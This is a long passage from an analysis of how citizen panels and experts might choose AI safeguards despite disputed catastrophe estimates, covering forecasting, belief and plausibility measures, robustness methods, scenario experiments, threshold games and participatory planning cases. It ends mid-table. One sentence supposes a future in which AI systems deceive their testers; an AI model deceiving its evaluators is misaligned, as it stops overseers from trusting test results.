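Numbers also show what evidence would change someone's mind. Suppose one person gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and gives an 80% chance to AI enabling a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid. If the attack happens, that person's estimate of catastrophe can rise to at most 12.5%, because they already expected the attack. Another person gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and the attack 1%. If it happens, their estimate could rise as high as 10% and still be consistent with their earlier probabilities. The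 two would know in advance that a grid attack might bring their estimates close together, which they could not have learned from the words "worried" and "sceptical".

Forecasts can also be useful for events that look unique. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Between those dates, commentators published confident articles on both sides of the question.

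Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this. They support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record, and they note that wars and political crises have far closer precedents than AI extinction does. The power grid example also describes what could happen, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the best available questions would barely narrow the real gap by 2030. A panel therefore has good reason to ask for forecasts of the conditions under which a safeguard fails, but much less reason to treat a forecast of extinction as a measurement.

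### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks the problem comes from using one number for several purposes. If someone has seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, how strongly should they expect a star?

There are at least three sensible answers. Only one face in six definitely has a star, so the *belief* in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Two faces definitely have no star, which leaves four that could, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. One of the three visible faces has a star, so a natural estimate of the *probability* is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. If the person could see every face, all three numbers would be the same.

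Lohn writes an expert's position as three shares that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The first share is the belief, and the plausibility is one minus the second. The probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first and second, so it ignores whatever the expert doesn't know. The following positions are Lohn's illustrations, not answers that experts have given:

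| Position | Certain it will happen (belief) | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert who claims full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An expert who claims almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| A possible skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| A possible concerned expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

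The first two experts would both tell a panel that the probability of catastrophe is 25%. One means that the evidence is complete and points mostly to safety, while the other means that there is hardly any evidence and a quarter of it points to catastrophe. The panel should treat these statements very differently, but it could not tell them apart if it asked only for a probability.

The last two rows have equal belief in catastrophe, although their probabilities differ 250-fold. If the real camps matched these rows, they would agree on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility. The arguments the two camps gave suggest they disagree about both kinds of evidence.

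In practice, a panel should ask each witness how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one. The answers would show whether a witness is reporting knowledge or a lack of it, and where research might help. An estimate based on 0.4% of the relevant information could change a great deal with further research, while one based on all of it should not change.

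These measures would not settle whether to adopt a safeguard. The licensing scheme from the opening example costs 1 unit, and its benefit is 100 units times the probability of catastrophe. For the expert who claims almost no knowledge, the benefit is 0.1 units if the panel uses belief, 25 if it uses probability and 99.7 if it uses plausibility. The scheme is worth far less than it costs on the first figure and far more on the other two, so the panel still needs a reason to act on one of them. People who fear catastrophe will favour plausibility and people who fear needless regulation will favour belief, so they would have the same disagreement as before in different terms.

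A government that always acted on plausibility would also take expensive precautions against every poorly studied danger, because plausibility is high for anything that nobody understands. Acting on belief has the opposite fault of treating missing evidence as reassuring.

The probability in the table also depends on the assumption that the unknown faces of the die resemble the known ones. If the person instead assumed that half of the unknown faces have stars, the probability of a star would rise from 33% to about 42%. For the expert who claims almost no knowledge, the same assumption would raise the probability of catastrophe from 25% to about 50%.

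The choice of method matters even more when combining experts' judgments. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, because each adds some evidence for it and neither offers any against it. If the remainder represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a combined belief of 4.2%, while a rival rule gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn concedes that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts have had less practice judging belief than probability. The proposal succeeds at its narrower aim of communicating risk better.

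### Probabilities hidden in the choice of futures

Followers of Broome object more fundamentally that people who use robustness do have probabilities but decline to state them. The worked comparison showed that the list of futures depends on unstated probabilities, and setting a pass mark likewise requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. These critics argue that if such judgements serve as probabilities and values, it would be more honest to write them down as such and check that they are consistent.

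The imaginary committee has the same problem, because saying that "most" of its members support a policy requires deciding how to count them. In the worked comparison, one analyst might give every percentage point of the severe future's probability equal weight, so that the range from 50% to 60% counts as much as the range from 0% to 10%. Another might give every factor of ten equal weight, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The second method seems natural when experts disagree by factors of a hundred. The table shows which safeguard each analyst would choose under Starr's rule and under approval voting with a pass mark of 60, along with the percentage of the committee that supports that choice.

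| How the analyst counts | Best on the most estimates | Good enough on the most estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Each percentage point equally, from 0% to 100% | Long pause (57%) | Long pause (62%) |
| Each factor of ten equally, from 0.01% to 100% | Light rules (69%) | Required testing (92%) |

Each of the three safeguards comes out best in at least one case. The scores are the same throughout, and neither analyst claims to know how likely the severe future is. Changing only the method of counting changes the choice from a long pause to a much lighter safeguard.

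The statistician Leonard Savage argued long ago that giving weights to several probability estimates reduces them to a single probability. Suppose a panel cannot tell whether the right estimate is 0.1%, 3% or 20%, and gives each an equal chance of being right. It has then committed itself to their average, 7.7%. This is a further problem for robustness if it relies on such weights, because it was meant to avoid settling on a single number.

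Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply to Savage's argument, which works only if exactly one member of the committee is right. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is poor, even a perfectly rational person would hold a whole range of estimates rather than a precise one. In that case the members are not rival candidates for a single right estimate, and counting them does not give a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Planners often say that the probabilities are "unknown", which suggests that a right answer exists and that nobody has found it.

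That defense is also unavailable for the more common version of the rule, which counts futures instead of probabilities. Exactly one future will happen, so a set of weights on futures looks like a set of probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to answer the objection that the rule implicitly uses probabilities in this version, and here the objection seems correct.

Similar judgements go into the ranges used in simulations, where they are harder to see. According to Helgeson, analysts rely on experts to set the highest and lowest value of each uncertain quantity, and a wider range makes a quantity more likely to appear in the final description of failures. Suppose a simulation of required testing includes the share of dangerous models that testers miss. Scenario discovery may leave this share out of the description if its range is 0% to 5%, but the share may dominate the results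 if the range is 0% to 80%. A skeptic and a concerned expert would probably choose different ranges, for much the same reasons they give different catastrophe estimates.

The best reply is that all this is true, but the judgements are now out in the open. In the Boston example, decision-makers declare the 95% target, which is a value judgement, before the analysis begins, and any resident can ask why it isn't 90%. A panel member can object that the list contains no future in which AI systems deceive their testers, or that the range for missed models is too narrow, and analysts can rerun the comparison to see whether it matters. Someone who disputes a P(doom) of 3% will find it much harder to challenge particular judgements, because the number combines dozens that the forecaster may be unable to separate.

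This advantage depends on how many judgements there are and who examines them. The environmental study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes had 41 uncertain quantities. Publishing all 41 ranges makes them available, but a group of residents with only two weekends could hardly examine them all. A single probability is cruder but in one respect easier to check, because a skeptic will object at once to "20%" but might overlook a range inside a simulation that has the same effect.

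Analysts can reduce this danger by translating the result back into probabilities at the end. In the worked comparison, they would tell the panel that choosing required testing makes sense only for someone who puts the probability of the severe future between about 6% and 43%, given the scores and how the remaining probability is divided. Both a follower of Broome and a citizen who has never heard of robust satisficing can check that statement.

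## Experiments on how people choose with scenarios and with forecasts

Researchers have run few direct tests of whether people choose differently when they see scenarios instead of probabilities. The most relevant, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), gave people the same decision with one of two displays and compared their recommendations.

### A fishery with two displays

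Participants had to recommend a fishery policy that balanced economic and environmental goals. According to Columbia University's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the researchers planned to tell them that scientists disagreed about key figures, such as the size of a sustainable catch. Participants used a computer dashboard to explore how different policies would perform in a wide range of futures. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dashboard with either scenarios or forecasts, and only the forecast version gave probabilities.

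Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, gave more details at a seminar on Californian water planning, reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios*. Of the 79 possible policies, the researchers had identified 18 as having relatively high expected value, and had designed five of those 18 to be robust.

Both groups explored the options in similar ways, and equal numbers found policies with high expected value. But people with the scenario display chose robust policies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to the worst futures. People with the forecast display were more likely to agree that they tended to picture a single future and plan for it.

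The researchers' published summary does not give the size of this difference, how many people took part or who they were, all of which a panel's organisers would want to know. Someone choosing at random among the 18 good policies would pick a robust one 28% of the time. If scenarios raised that to 33%, the choice of display would hardly matter, but if they raised it to 70%, the choice could determine what a panel recommends.

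The researchers had expected scenarios to help people discover a new policy that was neither on the initial list nor obvious. In the published study, the two groups explored the options similarly but chose differently. (Parker said at the seminar that scenario users were also more likely to explore the robust options, which is hard to reconcile with the published summary.) The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that scenarios change how people choose than that they help people invent options.

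### Better judgement or a push towards caution

Lisa Wainger, who chaired the seminar, suggested that the scenario display might involve "a little bit of a manipulation". Parker replied that the researchers had told participants the scenarios were not necessarily equally likely. Parker thought scenario users had discovered that they could protect the fishery against unlikely but frightening futures at little extra cost.

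The participants' choice looks wise because all five robust policies were among the 18 with relatively high expected value, so they gave up little by choosing one. A panel on AI may have to give up more. In the worked comparison, someone who gives the severe future a 0.4% chance does best with light rules, which have an expected score of about 80. If a display drew that person's attention to the severe future and they switched to required testing, their expected score would fall by about 2 points, a fairly small loss by their own estimate in exchange for protection against that future. Switching to the long pause would be a serious mistake by the same estimate, because their expected score would fall by 32 points.

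The forecast display could also distort judgement, because people who plan for one central future may neglect a catastrophe they consider possible. Since both displays might distort judgement, the experiment cannot show which choices were closer to what participants would have wanted after long reflection.

Another experiment could help settle this by varying the cost of the robust policies and the stated odds of the worst futures. People who were using the scenarios to judge better would buy less protection when it was more expensive or those odds were lower, while people who were simply frightened by the scenarios would buy about the same amount regardless.

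Parker recalled seeing minced beef labelled both "80% lean" and "20% fat", and thought giving both descriptions was a promising way to avoid steering people. A panel could similarly compare safeguards across scenarios without probabilities, then look at the break-even probabilities. If members change their minds after seeing the probabilities, they should work out why before they vote.

### Whether people can use scenarios that a computer finds

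Scenario discovery can produce descriptions of a policy's failures that are accurate but hard to picture. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues used two experiments and expert interviews to study how people react to these descriptions (*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, 2015).

The experiments concerned a technique that merges several uncertain quantities into one, which can make a description both shorter and more accurate. Participants liked the result mainly when the merged quantities were conceptually similar. For AI, most people would probably accept a scenario that merged the supply of chips and spending on data centres into "computing power". A quantity that combined the supply of chips with public trust in regulators might describe a policy's failures better, but it would have no clear meaning. Parker later said it may be worth giving up a little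 accuracy for intuitive dimensions, such as wetter or drier.

In the interviews, experts found scenarios from traditional qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem. They thought computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding and choosing between trade-offs. A panel could therefore start with a few qualitative scenarios and bring in computer-derived ones when it begins comparing safeguards.

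This evidence shows what people preferred and found useful, but not how well they understood the information they were given. A stricter test would give participants a scenario-discovery rule and a new future, ask them whether the policy would fail in that future, and check their answers against the model.

### Experts before and after a scenario workshop

Companies have used scenarios since the 1960s, but there is little evidence about how this affects managers' judgement. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three experiments on this question, all with students.

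Two of the three experiments had conflicting results on how scenarios affect confidence. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests they became less confident. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students who read scenarios became more confident than a control group in their long-range forecasts of, for example, Chicago's murder rate. Schoemaker's study had no control group, and the business students knew their topics better than the psychology students did, so either difference might explain the conflict. In the third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, scenarios made people less sensitive to how the researchers framed a problem, and participants rated their own decisions as better.

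Phadnis and colleagues instead studied executives, officials and other experts at three workshops for American transport agencies. At two of them, the experts first judged whether an agency should make investments such as highways, rail lines and ports. They spent the morning on one randomly assigned scenario, then judged the investments again. After lunch they learned how the investments had fared in the other scenarios and judged them a final time.

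The full set of scenarios had no overall effect on confidence. At a workshop for an ocean port, 69% of the individual judgements changed, but the changes cancelled out, so average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

A single scenario did have a systematic effect on the judgements of experts at the port. When they changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if their group had found it useful in its scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if the group had found it wasteful. Experts changed only 37% of the judgements they had been certain about beforehand, compared with 71% of all judgements.

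This finding is partly circular, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. It still suggests a risk for panels that save time by giving each table only one scenario. Members assigned "rapid progress, no cooperation" may favour strict safeguards while members at the next table favour light ones, only because they were given different scenarios. Every member should therefore see every scenario before voting.

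At the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of funding infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% after it, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion with colleagues might have had the same effect without scenarios. The statistical tests also treated 351 recommendations as independent although only 27 people made them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

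### How scenarios can mislead

People still assign probabilities to scenarios that come without them. Facilitators often ask for "plausible" futures, hoping that people will think more broadly than if asked for "probable" ones. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording has this effect on 264 online participants with university degrees. Participants saw diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths and house prices, then gave high and low values for a date some months ahead. The researchers asked some for probable values, some for plausible values and some for surprising ones.

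The average gap between the high and low house prices was about £76,000 for people asked for "probable" values, £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was statistically significant for house prices but not for COVID-19 deaths. Making the diagrams more complex had no significant effect.

A facilitator's choice of adjective could therefore affect which AI futures a panel considers. Members asked for plausible futures may leave out extinction because they think it improbable, but they may include it if asked for surprising ones. Because the wording favours either skeptics or concerned experts, organisers should agree on it with both groups before the panel meets.

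Parker described several other hazards at the seminar, but said researchers had largely neglected to study them in scenario exercises. The table separates effects that scenario experiments have examined from those Parker infers from other psychological research.

| Possible effect | Basis |
|---|---|
| People pay more attention to worst cases | Gong and colleagues found this in the fishery task |
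| People treat "plausible" much like "probable" | Derbyshire and colleagues found this, with a small difference for house prices |
| People become less overconfident | Experiments with scenarios disagree |
| A vivid story seems likelier because it is easy to recall | Inferred from research on memory and risk |
| Added detail makes a story seem likelier | Inferred from research on the conjunction fallacy |
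| A short list suggests that its items are equally likely | A concern of Parker's; the fishery researchers warned participants against it |
| Discussing one idea stops people from producing others | Inferred from research on brainstorming |

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. In Parker's example, a hot, urbanised future may feel more likely than a hot future, although every hot, urbanised future is also a hot one. Stories about AI catastrophe are especially likely to prompt this mistake. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 35% chance, but a listener may find it more convincing than a bare claim that AI is dangerous. A concerned expert could fairly reply that there are many routes to catastrophe, so the probability of one story understates the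 total, but the vividness of a story is still not evidence that it is likely.

Seeing scenarios as equally likely could also change a decision. A panel member who reads three one-page scenarios might unconsciously give each a one-in-three chance. In the worked comparison, that would be enough to move them from light rules to required testing, even if they would have put the chance of the severe future at 0.4% when asked directly.

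Better evidence would require more experiments, but some scholars doubt their value in this field. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, count 23 ways of constructing scenarios and say that researchers have tested few of them. They quote the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who objected that laboratories remove the complexity that determines how organisations behave. They reply that researchers can still test parts of the process, even if its overall effect depends on all of them together. That seems right for a question as narrow as whether people read a one-page scenario as a forecast.

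### Games with a hidden threshold

A robust safeguard is of little use if the parties who agree to it don't carry it out. Rival AI developers would have to accept the losses from a pause without knowing how capable a system must be to become dangerous. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that such uncertainty undermines cooperation on AI safety, and cites evidence that cooperation in experimental games collapses when players are uncertain about the location or consequences of a catastrophic threshold.

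In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every player lost €15.

When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, four groups contributed enough to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was 140 to 160, no group avoided the loss.

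The incentives explain why such a small change mattered. Suppose a group plans to contribute enough to be safe wherever the threshold lies. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, which is its cost minus the player's own return. If the threshold's range is 10 chips wide, holding back adds a 10% chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player loses money on average. If the range is 20 chips wide, the added chance is only 5% and the expected loss is €0.75, which is less than the player saves. The saving equals the expected loss when the range is 15.8 chips wide.

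Players also kept their promises less often when the threshold was uncertain. They made non-binding pledges before contributing, and 98% gave at least what they had pledged when they knew the threshold, compared with only 18% when it could be anywhere between 100 and 200. This is discouraging for a government that relies on voluntary promises to pause.

However, the experiment supports only half of Mengesha's claim. Barrett and Dannenberg tested uncertainty about where the threshold was. They say theory and earlier experiments suggest that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing it has no effect. Disagreement over how bad an AI catastrophe would be may therefore harm cooperation less than disagreement over which systems are dangerous.

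The players also knew the odds, since every number in the range was equally likely. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier threshold experiments generally modelled uncertainty this way. People who dispute P(doom) have no such agreed odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that in some studies groups do worse when the odds are completely unknown than when they are known, while other studies find no significant difference. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

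The effect of uncertainty also depends on how much the group has to give up. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a ten-round online game with 750 people. When the threshold averaged half of the players' money, uncertainty did not reduce contributions. When it averaged three-quarters, 64% of groups contributed enough to reach a known threshold, but only 28% contributed that much when the threshold was uncertain.

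Halfway through this experiment, some groups received a warning that the threshold was higher than they had thought. They contributed more afterwards, but only 28% reached the new average threshold after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one. Neither rate was significantly higher than that of groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the start. For AI, this is a reason to choose signposts that appear early, since even a clear one may come too late for people to make up the shortfall.

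Results from people who depend on a shared resource look more hopeful. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk and uncertainty*, had 256 Colombian fishers play a fishing game in groups of four. Some groups faced a climate event that would slow the fish's recovery. The event was certain for some of these groups, had a 50% chance for others, and had a chance somewhere between 10% and 90% for the rest. Fishers facing the event generally took fewer fish than those in a comparison group, and the reduction was largest when they knew the chance was 50%.

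The games were too different for this result to contradict the earlier experiments, although Rocha and colleagues present it as a contradiction. The fishers were uncertain whether the event would happen, whereas the students were uncertain where the threshold was. The researchers' measure of cooperation, which compared each fisher's catch with a fair and safe share, also did not rise or fall significantly.

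The fishers could talk freely, while the students could exchange only proposed targets and pledges. Fishers who reached agreements were better at keeping the stock above the threshold, especially when they agreed on strict quotas rather than a vague promise to fish less. The agreements may not have caused this restraint, since groups that get on well may find it easier both to agree and to restrain themselves. Still, the result suggests that organisers should give participants time to negotiate specific commitments.

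### The distance from a panel on AI

None of these experiments showed participants an AI scenario or a catastrophe estimate. The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares was about AI, but it had no comparison group. People may react differently to extinction than to an empty fishery, which can sometimes recover. They may focus on extinction so strongly that no other future matters to them, or dismiss it as science fiction.

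Researchers would also find it harder to judge which choices were good. In the fishery task they had built the model, so they knew which five policies were robust. With AI, whether a long pause is robust depends on scores that skeptics and concerned experts dispute. An experimenter could show that scenarios make people favour a pause, but could not call that choice right or wrong without taking a side in the dispute.

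Few of the participants deliberated as a citizen panel would. The people who estimated house prices worked alone for about twenty minutes. The transport experts talked for a day, but they were professionals the agencies had invited for their knowledge. The conflict in the threshold games was over who should pay. Everyone in a group received the same account of the danger, and nobody had to persuade a player who thought the threshold did not exist.

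## Planning projects that brought in stakeholders and residents

The experiments took participants at most a day and had no lasting consequences for them. Planners have also used these methods with people who had to live with the outcome, most often in disputes over water. These projects had higher stakes than the experiments, but they are weaker tests of the methods because nobody can rerun a river negotiation without the computer model to see whether the parties would have agreed anyway.

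### Water disputes on the Colorado River and in Monterrey

The Colorado River provides water and power to nearly 40 million people in the southwestern United States. A 1922 agreement allots 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, half to four upstream states and half to three downstream states (an acre-foot would cover an acre one foot deep). A 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million. Demand is rising, and climate research suggests that the river may carry much less water than it used to.

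In 2010, the seven Colorado River states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began studying whether the river could meet its users' needs up to 2060. The bureau first had RAND try out robust decision-making on the problem, then adopted it for the study. This became the best-known use of the method with rival water users.

Analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. They ran these through the bureau's planning model, which simulates the river and 12 reservoirs month by month. They focused on whether the upstream states would let an average of 7.5 million acre-feet a year pass downstream over each ten-year period, and whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, would stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

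Under existing management, the downstream states would be in trouble if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow over an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical record contained such conditions, so nobody could easily dismiss them as far-fetched.

Stakeholders then put together four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One package prioritized a reliable supply and another the environment. A third combined all the measures in those two, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. In futures with declining supply, the reliability and combined packages protected Lake Mead best, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well, for about $5 billion. The package of shared measures kept costs down but provided less protection,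 while the combined package contained measures that some stakeholders might never accept.

The states and the bureau have since gone ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret, so people with different priorities did agree on some action. But anyone could have found the shared measures without a simulation by comparing the two lists. The simulation added an estimate of how much would remain to be done after those measures.

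In 2015 Bloom extended the analysis by varying how early the basin would act. In each version, managers added the next measure on a ranked list when either of two reservoirs, or the average flow of the previous five years, fell below a set level. No version was best in every future. Acting early led to overspending in wet futures and waiting led to shortages in dry ones, so a planner's choice depended partly on how likely the dry futures seemed. If the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%, the study's measures would probably not be enough, and the basin would need bigger changes such as water markets or new pricing. The most disruptive options therefore brought back the argument about probabilities, even though the parties had an established model and long records of the river's flow.

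Bloom also simulated how a planner would learn which future was unfolding. In 2012 the planner assigned a 50% chance to declining supply, 25% to severe decline and 25% to anything milder. The simulated decline was severe. By 2040 the planner had ruled out the milder futures but was still unsure whether the decline was severe.

In 2010, state authorities proposed a 370-kilometre aqueduct to bring water to Monterrey, Mexico, from Veracruz, a less developed state. The proposal caused a long controversy, and partly in response, the city's water policy community decided in 2016 to draw up its first long-term plan. Researchers held three workshops where government agencies, companies, campaign groups, universities and the public water utility helped choose the uncertainties, options and measures of success. The plan combined inexpensive early actions with further steps for different future conditions.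 Moallemi, Zare and colleagues (2023) say in *Knowledge co-production for decision-making in human-natural systems under uncertainty* that the study avoided the costly and risky aqueduct.

This is the clearest case here of a dispute that ended in a different decision. But the aqueduct was controversial before the study began, so its opponents might have stopped it without any modelling. The Monterrey study's first author, Edmundo Molina-Perez, also co-wrote the review that reports the study's success.

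### Officials and students in The Hague

The Dutch city of The Hague wants a climate-neutral transport system. *Participatory Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Führer, 2025) describes workshops where the city's policymakers and civil servants looked for policies that would achieve this in many possible futures. They agreed on a list of goals and ways to measure them, drew diagrams of how the transport system works, and proposed interventions. They then listed future events and trends that might cause problems and judged how well each intervention would work if they happened. They did all this by discussion, without a simulation.

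The officials' main worries were funding, capacity and public acceptance. Führer found that they could imagine varied futures and spot unintended consequences, and they came away with a shared understanding of the problem. Führer's summary lists six products of the workshops, such as the diagrams and the list of interventions, but none is a decision by the city. All the participants worked for the same municipality, so the exercise could not show whether opponents would agree.

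*Participatory model-based policy exploration for the mobility transition* (Führer, d'Hont and colleagues, 2025) describes two workshops in which students, rather than officials, used a computer model Führer had built of a city's transport. One workshop was for business students and the other for students at a technical university. In each pair, one student played a city government that wanted cleaner travel, and the other played a transport company that wanted profits and a good public image. Each could pick one of three policies or do nothing, which made 16 combinations. The model simulated 1,000 residents who chose how to travel over ten years and learned about new options from their neighbours. The researchers ran every combination five times in each of 100 futures. The model was too slow to run during a workshop, so they gave the students graphs of the results.

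For each combination, one graph showed the average share of trips by car, bicycle and so on, while another showed a separate line for each future. The students understood that widely spread lines meant more uncertainty, but they mostly relied on the average. This defeats much of the purpose of exploratory modelling, because an average hides the futures in which a policy fails. After the workshop, the students felt slightly more certain about the effects of five of the six policies, though there were too few students for a statistical test. When the researchers asked what future events might upset their policies, most of their answers resembled problems already in the news.

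The two groups performed about equally well, which suggests that educated people can use such results without modelling experience. The workshops provide much less evidence about agreement, because the researchers assigned the students their conflicting interests that day. The 100 futures also differed in only four quantities, such as how many residents reconsider their travel habits each year. Presumably few students arrived with strong opinions about those, whereas the two camps in the AI dispute have argued about catastrophe for years.

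Führer and colleagues expect real decision-makers to find the exercise harder, because they answer to organisations and face legal, financial and political risks. They add that Dutch planners have a strong tradition of seeking consensus, so even a success with officials in The Hague might not carry over to more adversarial countries.

### A design for carbon removal

Removing carbon dioxide from the air resembles AI policy in that many of the technologies have no large-scale record. But the models that inform international climate targets rely heavily on them, especially on burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide. Workman, Darch and colleagues (2021), in *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty*, object that this reliance partly reflects the models' assumptions and has polarised the debate. They propose instead the five-stage version of robust decision-making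 mentioned earlier. Participants might ask, for example, what would replace burning plants for energy if nobody built the carbon dioxide storage, or how much farmland and wildlife they would give up for a lower temperature.

Workman and colleagues did not carry out this design. They call their paper a first step and say that using the method would take a large research effort with much wider participation. They expect stakeholders to be more likely to accept the results, which would make governments more likely to implement them, but the paper has no participants on whom to test this prediction.

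The design also shows how participation can shrink when a problem is global. Workman and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest either assembling a group of representative stakeholders or using a set of commonly used objectives in their place. Policymakers would be the main participants in the early rounds, when the group settles the goals and the range of futures. Organizers of a project on international AI rules would be tempted to limit participation in the same way, since they could never assemble everyone whom AI affects.

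### Lay citizens in the United States and Poland

Researchers, educators and policy practitioners founded the Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network (ECAST) in 2010. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (2021) explains that they wanted to steer science and technology towards better outcomes by including more of the public. The network has held public deliberations on biodiversity, space, climate and energy. According to ASTC, an association of science centres, ECAST's method has three participatory phases, starting with framing the problem. In many other projects, specialists frame the problem before citizens arrive. Involving the public earlier would give them some influence over which futures a panel considers.

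One set of American forums dealt with local hazards such as rising seas. InformalScience, a website about learning outside school, describes a 2015–2018 project under Arizona State University and the Museum of Science in Boston that planned forums in Boston and Phoenix, then in six more cities. Participants examined data, heard one another's views and made decisions together, according to the *FINAL Science Center Public Forums Summative Evaluation Report* (2019). They reported learning a lot about hazards and how communities can prepare for them, although they already knew a good deal.

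These forums gave participants information about a hazard and had them decide together what to do. A full test across futures would also have them look for conditions in which their chosen plan fails, then improve it. The learning gains suggest that lay people can follow the material, but participants reported those gains themselves, and people can learn a great deal about flooding and still disagree about whether to build a sea wall.

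The Polish citizens' assembly on food better shows how lay people handle expert disagreement. *Citizens' Assembly on Food Policy*, from the German research institute RIFS, describes the event, which RIFS helped two Polish organisations run over two weekends in Warsaw in 2024. The organisers recruited 65 people to mirror the Polish population, of whom 58 came to the first weekend and 52 to the second. The participants had to recommend how to ensure that food in Poland is high-quality and environmentally friendly by 2030. The subject was contentious, and farmers had recently protested against the European Union's environmental programme.

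Before the assembly, 16 experts took part in a structured exchange of opinions to establish where they agreed and disagreed. The organisers then paired experts with different or opposing views for the first weekend's presentations. After each pair spoke, groups of six to eight members discussed what they had heard and chose one or two questions to ask both experts.

The second weekend began with the results of the experts' exchange. Some members were surprised that the experts disagreed, even though the previous weekend they had heard from experts whom the organisers had paired for their differences. The organisers explained that experts' opinions depend partly on their background, and that topics without a consensus are ideal for citizens to deliberate on. This is a good answer when experts differ over priorities, but it is less helpful when they differ over a fact that determines whether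 a policy works, because members then need a way to proceed without knowing who is right.

The members then approved 32 recommendations, each with more than 80% support (at least 42 of the 52 votes). Even the least popular proposal received 44%. The two most popular recommendations, with 96% support each, were for more education about food and for stricter limits on pesticides and other harmful substances.

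So much agreement is impressive for a contentious subject, but the voting method made it easier to reach, because members voted on each proposal separately and could support one without giving up another. At least eight of the 32 recommendations call for subsidies, financial incentives or other public money, and a member could vote for all of them. In the organisers' survey, 44 of the 49 respondents were satisfied or extremely satisfied with the outcome. But the survey took place after the event, so it could not show whether opponents had come to agree or most members had agreed from the start.

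The assembly's agenda had no session for testing the proposals against different possible futures. Members could have asked, for instance, whether subsidies for organic farming would still be a good idea if there were several bad harvests or if cheap imports drove down prices. Instead, they checked and refined the wording of their recommendations. A representative of the agriculture ministry commented on the results on the last day, and the ministry indicated support for a follow-up meeting.

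### Using AI to build the model

Turning participants' descriptions of a problem into a working simulation takes a lot of time and specialist labour, which is one reason to leave lay people out. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write the first draft. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant a plain-language description and asked it to identify the model's parts, such as decisions, goals and deep uncertainties. ChatGPT then described the problem from two parties' points of view, combined these descriptions into one model, and wrote the code. A researcher checked the output at every step and asked for corrections.

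No stakeholders took part, and both problems were hypothetical. One was the polluted-lake problem described earlier, and the other concerned a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. For the electricity problem, the researchers tried both a full description and a brief one such as a non-specialist might give. They checked whether each answer matched a full description they had written beforehand, and tested the finished programs. The table gives averages over four attempts at each task.

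| Task | Parts of the model found at first | Rounds of correction over all four steps |
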